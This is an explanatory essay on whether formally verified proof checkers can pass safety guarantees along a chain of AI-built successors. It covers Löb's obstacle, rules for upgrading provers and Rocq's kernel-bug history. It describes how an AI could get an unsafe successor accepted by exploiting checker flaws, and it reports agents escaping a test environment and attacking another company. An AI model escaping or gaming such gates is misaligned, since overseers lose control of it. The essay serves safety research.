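# How Much Trust a Formally Verified Successor AI Can Inherit

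## What a proof could pass from one AI to the next

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have used it on chips, compilers and operating systems, and some AI researchers want to require it for AI systems that build other AI systems. An AI that designs its own successor would have to supply a proof that the successor is safe, and a computer would check the proof before anyone switched the successor on. The appeal is that nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. But people would still need to trust many other things, and their confidence in the successor would depend on how much they trusted those.

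### Specifications, proofs and kernels

In a routine that sorts a list of numbers, the program text is the *implementation*, and the *specification* is the exact mathematical statement of what the program must do or never do. If the specification required only that each number in the output be no larger than the next, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list would meet it. A second clause excludes that program by requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A *proof* then shows, from the defined meaning of the programming language, that the output satisfies both clauses for every possible input. Unlike testing, a proof can cover lists nobody has tried, because it can use induction: the routine handles the empty list, and if it handles every list of n numbers, it handles every list of n + 1.

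Proofs about real programs are usually too long to check by eye, so people or AI systems write them in a *proof assistant*, software that checks them. Examples include Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light. In *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) define a type of sorted list in which adding a number to the front requires a proof that it is small enough to go there. This type captures the first clause of the specification but not the second, so a routine that always returned the empty list would still pass.

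The *kernel* is the part of a proof assistant that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. Everything else, including any AI, can only propose proofs. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, according to Freer and Subramanian. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, compares one common design to an operating system in which only the kernel may perform unsafe operations. A proof assistant with that design produces no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel. Other designs write out the whole proof so that an *independent checker*, a separately written program, can recheck it.

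A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of something false. *Consistency* is a property of the logic, which is consistent if it cannot prove a contradiction. Either can fail without the other, since a program without bugs may implement inconsistent axioms, and a buggy program may implement a consistent logic. The course page *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* says that an inconsistent set of axioms "proves too much no matter how elegant the software is". Every statement follows from a contradiction, so one accepted proof of a contradiction, called a *proof of False*, is enough to obtain an accepted proof that the empty-list program sorts correctly, or that any given AI is safe.

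The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold and that the proof does not cover.

### Why the author of the proof need not be trusted

The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be extremely hard. Checking one means going through it a step at a time. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny example with two yes-or-no quantities, x and y, and four conditions:

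1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x or y is false.

No choice of x and y meets all four conditions. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would make it false, so x must be true. But then condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 makes it false, which is a contradiction. The proof lists the conditions used in each step, so the checker never has to search. With 300 quantities, there would be about 10^90 combinations to rule out, but the checker would still only have to verify one step at a time. This might take a long time, since some proofs are enormous, but it would require no ingenuity.

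A proof can be checked mechanically, without knowing who wrote it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) turned this into a security mechanism. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, and an untrusted producer sends machine code with a proof. From the code itself, the recipient computes a formula, called the verification condition, which is true only if the code obeys the policy. The recipient then checks that the proof establishes this formula, so a valid proof of something irrelevant will not pass. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. The recipient still has to trust the checking program and the policy. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to AI systems, which would supply a machine-checkable proof with each answer.

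Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, splits belief in a checked proof into two questions: "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A program can answer the first. The second is whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean, and a person has to answer it because the intended meaning is informal. Philipp reports a case where a verified checker accepted a valid proof about the wrong problem. A solver called Sundance had ignored some of the commands in its input file, so it worked on a different problem from the one it was given.

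### The proposal

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies proof-carrying code to artificial general intelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". They want computing hardware that refuses to run any program without a valid proof that it meets the required specification. Humans would control the specification, with help from AI. AI systems would discover the algorithms and write the code and its proof, "but not the proof-checker". Tegmark and Omohundro think the checker can be simple enough for people to understand in full, and cite a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath system. They expect that the powerful systems deployed this way will generally not be neural networks, whose insides they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning, and AI would then convert what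 they had learned into ordinary code.

They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This holds in principle for a finite machine, since a proof could go through every reachable state. But such a proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store, so the absence of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

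The idea of a chain predates the 2023 proposal. Self-Aware Systems' *The Safe AI Scaffolding Strategy is a Positive Way Forward* (2013), an essay by Omohundro, compares safe AI development to the wooden forms that hold up a stone arch until it is complete. Developers would build a sequence of provably safe systems and use each to construct more powerful and less restricted ones. Combining this with the 2023 proposal gives a simple protocol in which each AI generation comes with a proof and runs only if the checker accepts that proof, regardless of the previous generation's good intentions. If the protocol worked perfectly, the hundredth system would deserve as much trust as the first.

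Writing proofs is no longer the obvious obstacle. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems given only a specification produced verified code in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A year later, Philipp's AI agents wrote every proof and every line of code for a family of verified checkers, while a human reviewed only the specifications. That already relaxes the rule that AI may not write the checker, although the agents did not write the underlying Isabelle kernel.

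The claim about incorrect theorems is true of proofs. In a consistent logic whose axioms are true, no amount of intelligence produces a proof of a false statement. But a real safety gate tests whether a particular program, running on a particular machine, accepts a particular file, and intelligence can help an AI get a file accepted without a valid proof.

### What has to hold

For an accepted file to mean that a successor is safe in the world, at least seven things must hold.

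- **Logic.** The axioms and rules must be consistent. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb blocks the obvious shortcut, in which a consistent system proves its own reliability.
- **Checker.** The kernel must apply the rules correctly. The software that reads the proof file and displays the theorem matters too. As Pollack points out, a reader who cannot relate the displayed text to the formula inside the checker learns nothing from its verdict.
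- **Specification.** It must exclude what people want it to exclude. Philipp's system freezes each specification after review, so that the agents working to it cannot quietly weaken it, but a wrong specification can be frozen too.
- **Compiler and runtime.** Many proofs concern source code. The machine executes a translation of it, alongside supporting software that the proof may not mention.
- **Processor design.** The circuit design must carry out each instruction as the manual defines it.
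- **Physical chip.** The manufactured object must behave like the design, including when it is old or hot.
- **Match between model and world.** A proof about a drone or a DNA synthesizer is a proof about a mathematical model of one.

Critics have objected most to the last item. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker argues that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone must still show that the model fits reality. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar case against Tegmark and Omohundro's claims about machines in the physical world. Their paper partly answers this objection. It lists bounding modelling errors as an open problem and proposes starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Starting there is sensible, but such properties fall far short of specifying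 a safe successor.

Both the checker and the successor depend on the compiler, the processor and the chip. Pollack's simple remedy for the checker is to run the same check on unrelated hardware with unrelated compilers. No remedy that simple helps the successor, which has to run on whatever machines it gets.

### How risk adds up over generations

If all seven links hold, the guarantee holds. So the guarantee can fail only if at least one link fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

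P(guarantee fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇

This inequality, the union bound, doesn't assume that the links fail independently. If each of seven links has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.7%. The probabilities for the individual links are hard to estimate. Pollack wrote that "no useful analysis seems possible" of the probability of error from software bugs in large computer calculations. The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements.

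Over many generations, the risk from a link depends heavily on whether it is shared or renewed. A shared link, such as a fixed logic or checker, is the same one in every generation, while a renewed link is new in each. If a renewed link carries an independent 0.1% risk of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure in n generations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If a shared link has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw, that risk is counted only once.

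| Generations | Renewed link | Shared link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |

If each generation adds a new risk, the total stays tolerable over an unlimited chain only if that risk shrinks fast enough. If it started at 0.1% and fell tenfold with each generation, the total would never exceed about 0.11%. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) gives the general condition that the per-step chances of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum. Scrivens then compares classifiers with sound verifiers. A classifier uses observed features to predict whether a change is safe, and has some error rate at every step. In a worked example with a million proposed changes and error rates that add up to 1, the best classifier could accept about 87 good changes. A sound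 verifier that recognizes half of the good changes accepts 500,000, with an error rate of zero. A real checker might be unsound, however, so using one replaces the separate risks at each step with a single risk shared by all of them.

Several links are harder to keep shared between generations than they look. A specification's wording can stay fixed while the system it describes changes, so someone has to restate what "access" or "shutdown" means for the new architecture. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that constraints verified for one version of a system may fail after the system revises itself. Chips and compilers also change, and a more capable successor may act in situations that the old world model never covered. If each generation writes its own checker, the checker becomes a renewed link too.

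This seems to favour one small checker that nobody ever changes, but the 0.1% in the table can stand for two very different quantities. The first is the chance that an honest proof triggers a flaw by accident, which may be tiny even for a checker with several bugs. The second is the chance that the checker has any exploitable flaw. The second is the one that matters when an AI has a reason to get a false proof accepted and can search for a way to do it, and for real software it may be close to 100%. Rocq and Lean have both had exploitable flaws.

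Finding an exploitable flaw also does more harm when the flaw is in a link that every generation shares, such as the proof checker, than when it is in one that is renewed each generation. A system accepted on a false proof isn't bound by what the proof claims, and it can use the same flaw to get its own successors accepted, so the guarantee fails for every later generation too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which inheritance turns a local failure into a persistent one. If people have kept the old proofs, they can repair the checker and rerun them all to find where the chain broke, but this would not undo what the unverified systems had done in the meantime.

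A second, independent checker helps because a false proof must then pass both, but only to the extent that the two have different flaws. Almost all of Philipp's agents ran on the same AI model, and Philipp does not treat their separate sessions as making their errors independent. Different kernels and solvers limit the effect of a shared mistake on the proofs, but the specifications have no similar protection.

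## Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself, and what a successor needs instead

A successor that makes its own decisions by proof raises a logical problem, even if every checker and chip works perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In their model, an AI takes an action only after it proves that the action is safe, using a theory T. A theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. One possible action is building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. In general, the parent can't approve a successor exactly as careful as itself unless T is inconsistent.

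### The obstacle

Suppose the successor will run a chemical plant, and an action is safe if it keeps the pressure in a tank below a limit. The parent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. If it did, the successor would hardly be more capable than the parent. The parent's trust therefore has to rest on abstract reasoning about the successor's properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this constraint the Vingean principle, a name it takes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

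The parent can prove from the successor's code that the successor takes an action only if T proves the action is safe. But it needs to conclude that the successor takes an action only if the action is safe. That requires the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". Anyone who relies on T assumes this principle, but the parent acts only on what T proves, so T would have to prove it.

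In 1955, Martin Löb published a theorem that shows when T can do so. T can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and arithmetic can encode strings as numbers. Here □φ stands for the statement "there is a proof of φ in T". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The derivation uses three facts. First, if T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Second, T proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ. Third, T proves □φ → □□φ, which formalizes the first fact within T. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

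1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T proves that the statement in step 1 is provable, and so it proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T also proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2, this gives □L → □φ.
4. By the supposition, □φ → φ, so T proves □L → φ.
5. The statement in step 4 is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since T proves L, it proves □L.
7. Steps 4 and 6 give φ.

The derivation works for any φ. Let φ be the claim that opening the inlet valve is safe when the tank is full. If T proved the missing principle for every action, including this one, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that opening the valve is safe. But T also proves by simple arithmetic that the tank would exceed its limit, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T can therefore prove the principle only for actions it already proves safe, and the parent doesn't need the successor's proofs for those.

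Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, which T can prove only if it also proves the contradiction.

### Successors with weaker theories

T cannot prove that all its theorems are true, but a stronger theory can. Let T₁ be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the successor reasons in T itself, and the sequence has no weaker theory left for the next one. Starting with a theory that contains every T_n doesn't avoid this, because the first successor must still receive a particular T_n, and n is finite. Mathematicians can extend the numbering beyond the finite numbers, but every descending sequence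 still ends after finitely many steps.

Each generation in a chain of this kind can also prove less than the one before, although the purpose was to build more capable successors. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. Standard arithmetic can prove this for a hydra of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The theory one level up can prove it for all heights, because it can use the fact that each of arithmetic's separate proofs is correct, so a successor one level down loses that result.

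Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the descent, both with odd side effects. In one, each theory relies on the next only if a certain number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Any particular number passes this test, assuming set theory is consistent, but the theory can't prove that all of them do, and this blocks Löb's argument. However, the first theory also proves that set theory is inconsistent, which is presumably false. The other way adds a constant κ of unknown value. As long as κ is above zero, any statement the theory proves about κ holds for κ − 1. People outside the system can let κ be as large as they like, so the trust can last for any finite number of generations. But it's unclear what κ would mean to an agent that reasoned this way about the real world.

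### An attempt in a real proof assistant

These constructions existed only on paper until Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a version in the proof assistant HOL4, described in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, explained the reason for the project in its announcement, *New paper* (2015): few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and theory alone might mislead researchers about where the engineering would be hard.

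Fallenstein and Kumar worked in one copy of higher-order logic (HOL), called outer HOL, and described a second copy, inner HOL, as a mathematical object within it. They wanted the kind of principle the parent lacks, namely that if inner HOL proves a formula, the corresponding statement is true in outer HOL. Kumar and others had already supplied half of it with a machine-checked theorem that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model. A model is an interpretation that assigns a set to each type of object and a member of one of those sets to each expression.

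The other half was building one model in which inner formulas mean the same as their outer counterparts. Given an expression such as "the number after x", their program works up from the expression's smallest parts to produce a theorem that the inner version denotes a faithful copy of the outer value. MIRI reported that the most serious unforeseen difficulty came from polymorphism, the feature that lets one definition apply to many types. The program has to keep the copies of different types separate, or it can't distinguish one use of a definition from another.

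Outer HOL still can't prove that the required model exists, because that would prove HOL consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So Fallenstein and Kumar assumed the model exists, in the form of a type large enough to hold a whole universe of sets. They aimed to make this equivalent to a standard assumption in set theory, the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is an infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. Inner HOL cannot use the same assumption again, so a successor that reasons in inner HOL has a weaker system. To let the reasoning repeat, they implemented a relative of the κ method, called model polymorphism, and assumed an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

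This shows that a real proof assistant can carry out the reasoning, and what extra axioms it requires. It isn't a proof about any agent. The planned next step was to build toy agents that reason this way, under a grant whose abstract includes the same Gödelian difficulty. The Future of Life Institute published that abstract. In slides from January 2017, Kumar (2017) still called proofs for AI premature because their specifications were unclear.

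### One fixed system for every generation

Adam Chlipala, who works on formal verification, disagrees that each generation has to justify a proof system. Chlipala's essay *Safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers* treats self-compiling compilers as a test case for safe self-improvement. In discussion of the essay, Chlipala proposed fixing a single formal system at the start, consisting of a syntax for formulas and proofs and an algorithm for checking them. Each successor would come with a proof in that formal system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists, so no generation would have to invent a new logic or show that one is consistent.

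This avoids Löb's theorem because the gate checks one finished proof, whereas the parent in the 2013 model has to approve in advance every proof its successor will ever find. Once there is a proof of φ, T does not also have to prove that provable statements are true.

However, the theorem that the gate demands must be worded carefully. "This system and all its descendants are safe" would generally bring the obstacle back, since T would have to show that descendants with accepted proofs really are safe. A workable theorem has two clauses, both about the system's own behaviour: it never does anything forbidden, and it never starts another system unless the checker has accepted a proof of the same two clauses for that one. People outside can then argue by induction. If the first system's theorem is true, that system starts only systems with accepted proofs. If their theorems are also true, the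 next generation behaves in the same way, and so on down the chain. T never has to prove this conclusion about the whole chain, but the people who draw it must believe that T's theorems about safety are true.

### Why consistency is enough

That belief can be quite modest for claims that something bad never happens. Kang and Kim (2026) show in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that such a theorem of T is true as long as T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic to check finished calculations.

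1. Suppose T proves that a program never violates its specification, and suppose this is false.
2. Then there is some input on which the program commits a violation after some finite number of steps.
3. T can reproduce that run as a calculation, step by step, so T proves that the violation occurs.
4. T has now proved both that no violation ever occurs and that one does, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent T might prove false statements about other matters, but it can't prove a false claim of this form. This argument doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because it assumes that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. People can accept that assumption from outside T, as they do when they rely on ordinary mathematics. Kang and Kim point out that each new program brings a new safety claim, while every proof in T shares the assumption that T is consistent, which mathematicians have studied for a century.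 All the successors in a chain verified in T therefore rely on the same consistency assumption.

The four-step argument works only for claims that a finite run could refute. No finite run can refute "The system will eventually shut down when told to", because the system might always shut down later. Consistency is too weak to guarantee that a proved claim of this kind is true, as an artificial example shows. Take a consistent theory T and add the false axiom that T is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory is still consistent. Suppose a machine responds to a shutdown command by searching for a contradiction in T, and switches off only if it finds one. The enlarged theory proves that the machine will switch off, but it never does, because T has no contradiction. If the specification instead requires shutdown within a million steps, a finite run can reveal a failure, and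 the four-step argument applies again. So there is a logical reason, as well as a practical one, to include deadlines in specifications for successors.

Consistency does not guarantee the other links, such as the match between model and world. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through its package registry and attacked the company Hugging Face. The testers had modelled the registry as a channel for fetching software packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof based on that model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

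### Accepting a new prover

A fixed system might become a burden, since later generations may want shorter proofs, new notation or faster checkers. A rule for upgrading the prover would allow these changes. But if the rule requires the old prover to show that everything the new one proves is true, it leads back to the descending theories, because Löb's theorem prevents a prover from showing this about its equal. Arranging provers in a circle, so that each proves the next one sound, doesn't help. If A proves that B is sound and B proves that C is sound, then A can prove that C is sound, and repeating this step around the circle ends with A proving its own soundness.

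Under a better rule, the old prover has to show only that it can prove everything the new one can, not that what the new one proves is true. Every prover trivially meets this condition with respect to itself, so nothing forces later generations to become weaker. Once accepted, the new prover can do everything the old one was allowed to do, including accept a third by the same rule. The proof checker Milawa uses a similar rule in practice.

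The rule allows abbreviations and specialised shortcuts, but no later prover can prove anything that the first one couldn't. It also rejects some harmless candidates, which is the right kind of mistake for a safety gate. For example, a new checker might run some unrelated program for as many steps as the submitted proof has symbols. If the program is still running at the end, the checker examines the proof normally, and if the program has stopped, it accepts anything. If the program would run forever, the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. But the old prover may be unable to show that, and then the rule rejects the new checker.

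The rule has a less obvious gap. When the new prover accepts a statement, it follows in the old system only that an old-style proof of the statement *exists*. A consistent theory can prove that a proof exists when none does. The enlarged theory in the shutdown example, for instance, proves that T contains a proof of a contradiction, which it does not. So the rule requires the first system to be right about which proofs exist, as well as consistent. Chlipala's option of proving that a proof exists needs the same extra assumption.

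Requiring an explicit translator can close the gap. The old prover would have to show that a particular program, which always finishes, turns every proof the new checker accepts into one the old checker accepts. Any failure of the translator would show up in a finite calculation, so the theorem is true if the old system is consistent. In case of doubt, people could also run the translator and recheck the result with the old checker. The consistency of the old system and the correctness of the software and machines that run the checkers remain unproved.

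### Expected utility in place of proof

Another response is to stop requiring certainty. An agent that weighs probabilities only has to expect that its successor's choices are good, not prove it. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

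Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without the modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the single calculation settles everything, so there is no later decision to trust.

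In a second version, the agent chooses each response separately, which is closer to the case of a parent and a successor. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it could gain by rewriting its other self to press green. The theorem for this version therefore has to assume that such coordination failures don't occur. Under that assumption, the agent estimates that its later self will choose at least as well if left alone, so it expects to gain nothing by forcing the choice.

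Two of the assumptions limit what this could mean for successor AIs. First, the agent must know how valuable its best future action will be without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. Second, each modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications, whereas a newly designed successor would change a great many responses at once. Demski and colleagues expect that later work can relax this restriction considerably, but they present their current theorems as sketches.

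Even a finished theorem of this kind would not prove that an agent is safe. It would show that the agent sees no advantage in changing itself, but an agent with harmful goals could meet that condition as easily as one with good goals. It would show that a property lasts, but people would still have to establish by other means that the property is worth keeping. It also would not limit how often the agent's estimates are wrong.

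### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A more sweeping objection is that nobody can verify a sufficiently general AI at all. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that there is a "structural tension" between generality and certified safety. The argument starts from two classic theorems.

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Applied to safety, the proof starts with any program M and a program Q known to be unsafe. A third program runs M silently and then, if M halts, behaves like Q. The third program is unsafe exactly when M halts, so a verifier that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no algorithm can do.

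Real machines are finite, but this does not remove every limit on what can be verified. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), no algorithm can even list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure, so no algorithm can recognise every safety property that holds across all possible finite hardware configurations.

Both theorems are about a verifier that must give the right answer in every case. Sorting correctly is also a property of what a program computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly, yet people have proved particular sorting routines correct. A safety gate only has to avoid accepting unsafe designs, and it may reject any number of safe ones.

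Kang and Kim make the same distinction and describe how a proof for one design usually works. It relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves and that rules out a violation. Suppose the tank's limit is 100 units of pressure, the pressure can rise by at most 5 units per step, and the controller shuts the inlet whenever the pressure is 90 or more, which stops the rise. If the pressure starts below 90, it never exceeds 95, because one step from below 90 can't take it past 95 and the pressure doesn't rise once it reaches 90. This argument covers every possible run, however long, without simulating any.

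Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle the matter for any single finite system, but objects that there may be far too many states to search, as with the about 10^44 positions in chess. This is a good argument against brute force, but a weaker one against a designer who can choose a system with a short invariant. However, no one has found such an invariant for a general-purpose AI.

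The paper's result on self-modification is the most relevant to successors. It treats each step as a rule that turns one program into the next, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the step leaves its safety status unchanged. The theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which is what a gate is meant to prevent. Suppose the rule is "switch to the new program if the checker accepts its safety proof, and otherwise keep the old one". If the checker is sound, no safe program ever becomes unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting the permitted modifications can have this effect, though it also limits the capacity for self-improvement.

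The paper also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A small counterexample refutes this. In it, a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 0, and the modification rule depends on the program's answer to one fixed question. If the answer is 2 or more, the next program answers every question with that number plus 1. If the answer is 0 or 1, the next program always answers 0, and if there is no answer, the next program never answers anything. This rule meets the theorem's assumptions, since it turns the safe program that always answers 1 into an unsafe one. But if the first program always answers 2, its successor always answers 3, the next always answers 4, and so on forever. Every generation computes something different, and a one-line induction proves that all of them are safe.

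Two further results in the paper have similar limits. One shows that a verifier can be fooled forever if it judges a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but not against relying on proofs. The other shows that in a tower of AI supervisors, each watching the one below, certifying the top one is as hard as certifying the bottom one. This result assumes that every supervisor is a general, self-modifying AI. A fixed proof checker isn't, and doesn't need to be, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one.

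The theorems imply that the gate will reject some safe designs, including some whose safety cannot be proved in T. Kang and Kim show that a better AI prover finds more of the existing proofs within a given budget, but that no combination of prover and stopping rule can make "no proof found" a reliable sign that no proof exists. They conclude that engineers should build a system so that its safety is proved before deployment, since they may be unable to find a proof if they build the system first and try to verify it later.

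## Rocq: the bug record and the seven false proofs of March 2026

Rocq's logic has been more reliable than the program that implements it. Sozeau (2021) reported in *Touring the MetaCoq Project* that nobody had found an inconsistency in its rules in 30 years, except where a new axiom broke an assumption behind them. But at least once a year, someone reported a proof of False that the program had accepted, which Sozeau attributed to programming errors and unforeseen interactions between parts of the software. The kernel had about 20,000 lines of OCaml and another 10,000 lines of C for fast calculation, making it nearly four times as long as Lean's.

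### The list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs found since version 8.0, released in 2004. A typical entry lists the faulty component, the affected versions and who found the bug. It also records whether anyone has a working exploit and how likely users are to hit the bug by accident. A separate field covers coqchk, a second program that rechecks the compiled files Rocq produces.

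Debian's copy of *critical-bugs.md* for version 8.20, from 2024, lists 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. Of the fixed bugs, 19 were in the conversion machines, the parts of the kernel that decide whether two expressions compute to the same result. One of these machines confused cases of a data type that had more than 256 of them. Another translated some distinct names into the same name, which let a user equate True with False. Sixteen of the 19 bugs never affected coqchk, mostly because it leaves out the two fastest machines. Many other entries involve universes, recursion or modules (packages of definitions that users can combine and reuse).

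*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes an average of one critical bug a year. The list has 55 entries in 20 years, which suggests a higher rate of nearly three a year. The two rates differ partly because of what counts as a critical bug. Some entries describe proofs of False, but others describe memory errors, false statements about floating-point numbers in a library, or a command that fails to report an unsafe setting.

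The risk ratings mostly reflect the danger to honest users. One bug was rated "unrealistic to be exploited by chance", while another was rated critical because it made every calculation with a certain large-number library wrong on 32-bit machines. An unfixed weakness in coqchk is rated "none" because exploiting it requires a specially crafted file. That rating is reasonable for mathematicians, who have no motive to craft one, but it would be wrong for a safety gate that accepts compiled files from an untrusted AI.

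### The guard checker

Rocq treats a proof as a kind of program, and a proof by induction as a function that calls itself. For example, a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n can call itself on n − 1, stopping at zero. The *guard checker* is the part of the kernel that must reject any function whose calls might go on forever. Such a function only wastes time in most programming languages, but Rocq proofs can use a definition as an equation, so a function that never finishes can introduce a false equation.

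*Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) gives two short examples. The first defines f(0) as 0 and f(n) as f(n) + 1 for every other number, so computing f(1) would never produce an answer. If Rocq accepted this definition, it would follow that f(1) = f(1) + 1, which contradicts Rocq's proof by induction that no number equals its own successor. The second is a function that is supposed to turn any number x into a proof of False but does so by calling itself on x, which is a circular argument written as a program. Rocq accepts both definitions if the user switches the guard checker off.

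The guard checker's basic rule is that a function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, such as a list without its first item. Applied strictly, this rule would reject many harmless functions, so developers have kept adjusting it. Tan and Forster trace the checker from its first version in 1994 through a relaxation in 2012, restrictions in 2014 and 2022, and another relaxation in 2024. It is now about 1,000 lines of code by several people, and nobody can prove it correct until someone writes an exact specification for it.

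Rocq's faults can last a long time. One fault in Debian's copy of the list was probably present from the earliest versions and survived until December 2008. Others come back in new forms. The 2014 restriction removed a clash with propositional extensionality, an axiom that makes two statements equal if each implies the other. According to Rocq's release notes, version 9.1.0 removed another clash with the same axiom, three guard-checker faults that led to inconsistencies, and an inconsistency in the module system. Rocq's developers released that version in September 2025, so they were already finding holes in the guard checker before the AI search of March 2026.

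Lean's kernel does not have this component. As Tan and Forster explain, it has only a simpler built-in form of recursion, and other software must translate users' functions into that form. A mistake in that translation should not make the kernel accept a function that never finishes.

### Universe checking

A type of all types that included itself would allow a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself exactly if it did not. Rocq prevents this by sorting types into an endless series of levels, called *universes*, each of which belongs only to the levels above it. Users rarely write the levels themselves. Rocq collects constraints such as "level a is below level b" and rejects a definition if no choice of levels satisfies them all.

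Losing a single constraint can be enough to make the paradox possible again. In one old bug, Rocq left some constraints between modules out of its compiled files. The developer Enrico Tassi found this by running coqchk on a large library of mathematics, and according to the list, someone could exploit it by mistake. In another bug, the kernel simplified a level two steps above the bottom to one step above it.

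### An AI search for proofs of False

In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched for proofs of False in several proof checkers. The search used about 72 hours of computing and hints from experts, and it found seven such proofs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, which are independent Lean checkers.

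Security advisories published later credit Stérin with finding at least two faults in the guard checker. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes one that involves functions defined inside another function. To determine which of their inputs stay the same from call to call, the guard checker examines only the calls that a function makes to itself. If two functions call only each other, there are no such calls, so it treats every input as unchanging. An input can then grow with each call while the guard checker still treats it as small. As in Tan and Forster's example, the result is a number equal to its own successor.

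This fault dates from version 8.20, released in 2024. The latest relaxation in Tan and Forster's history came that same year and concerned the same kind of nested function, so it probably introduced the fault.

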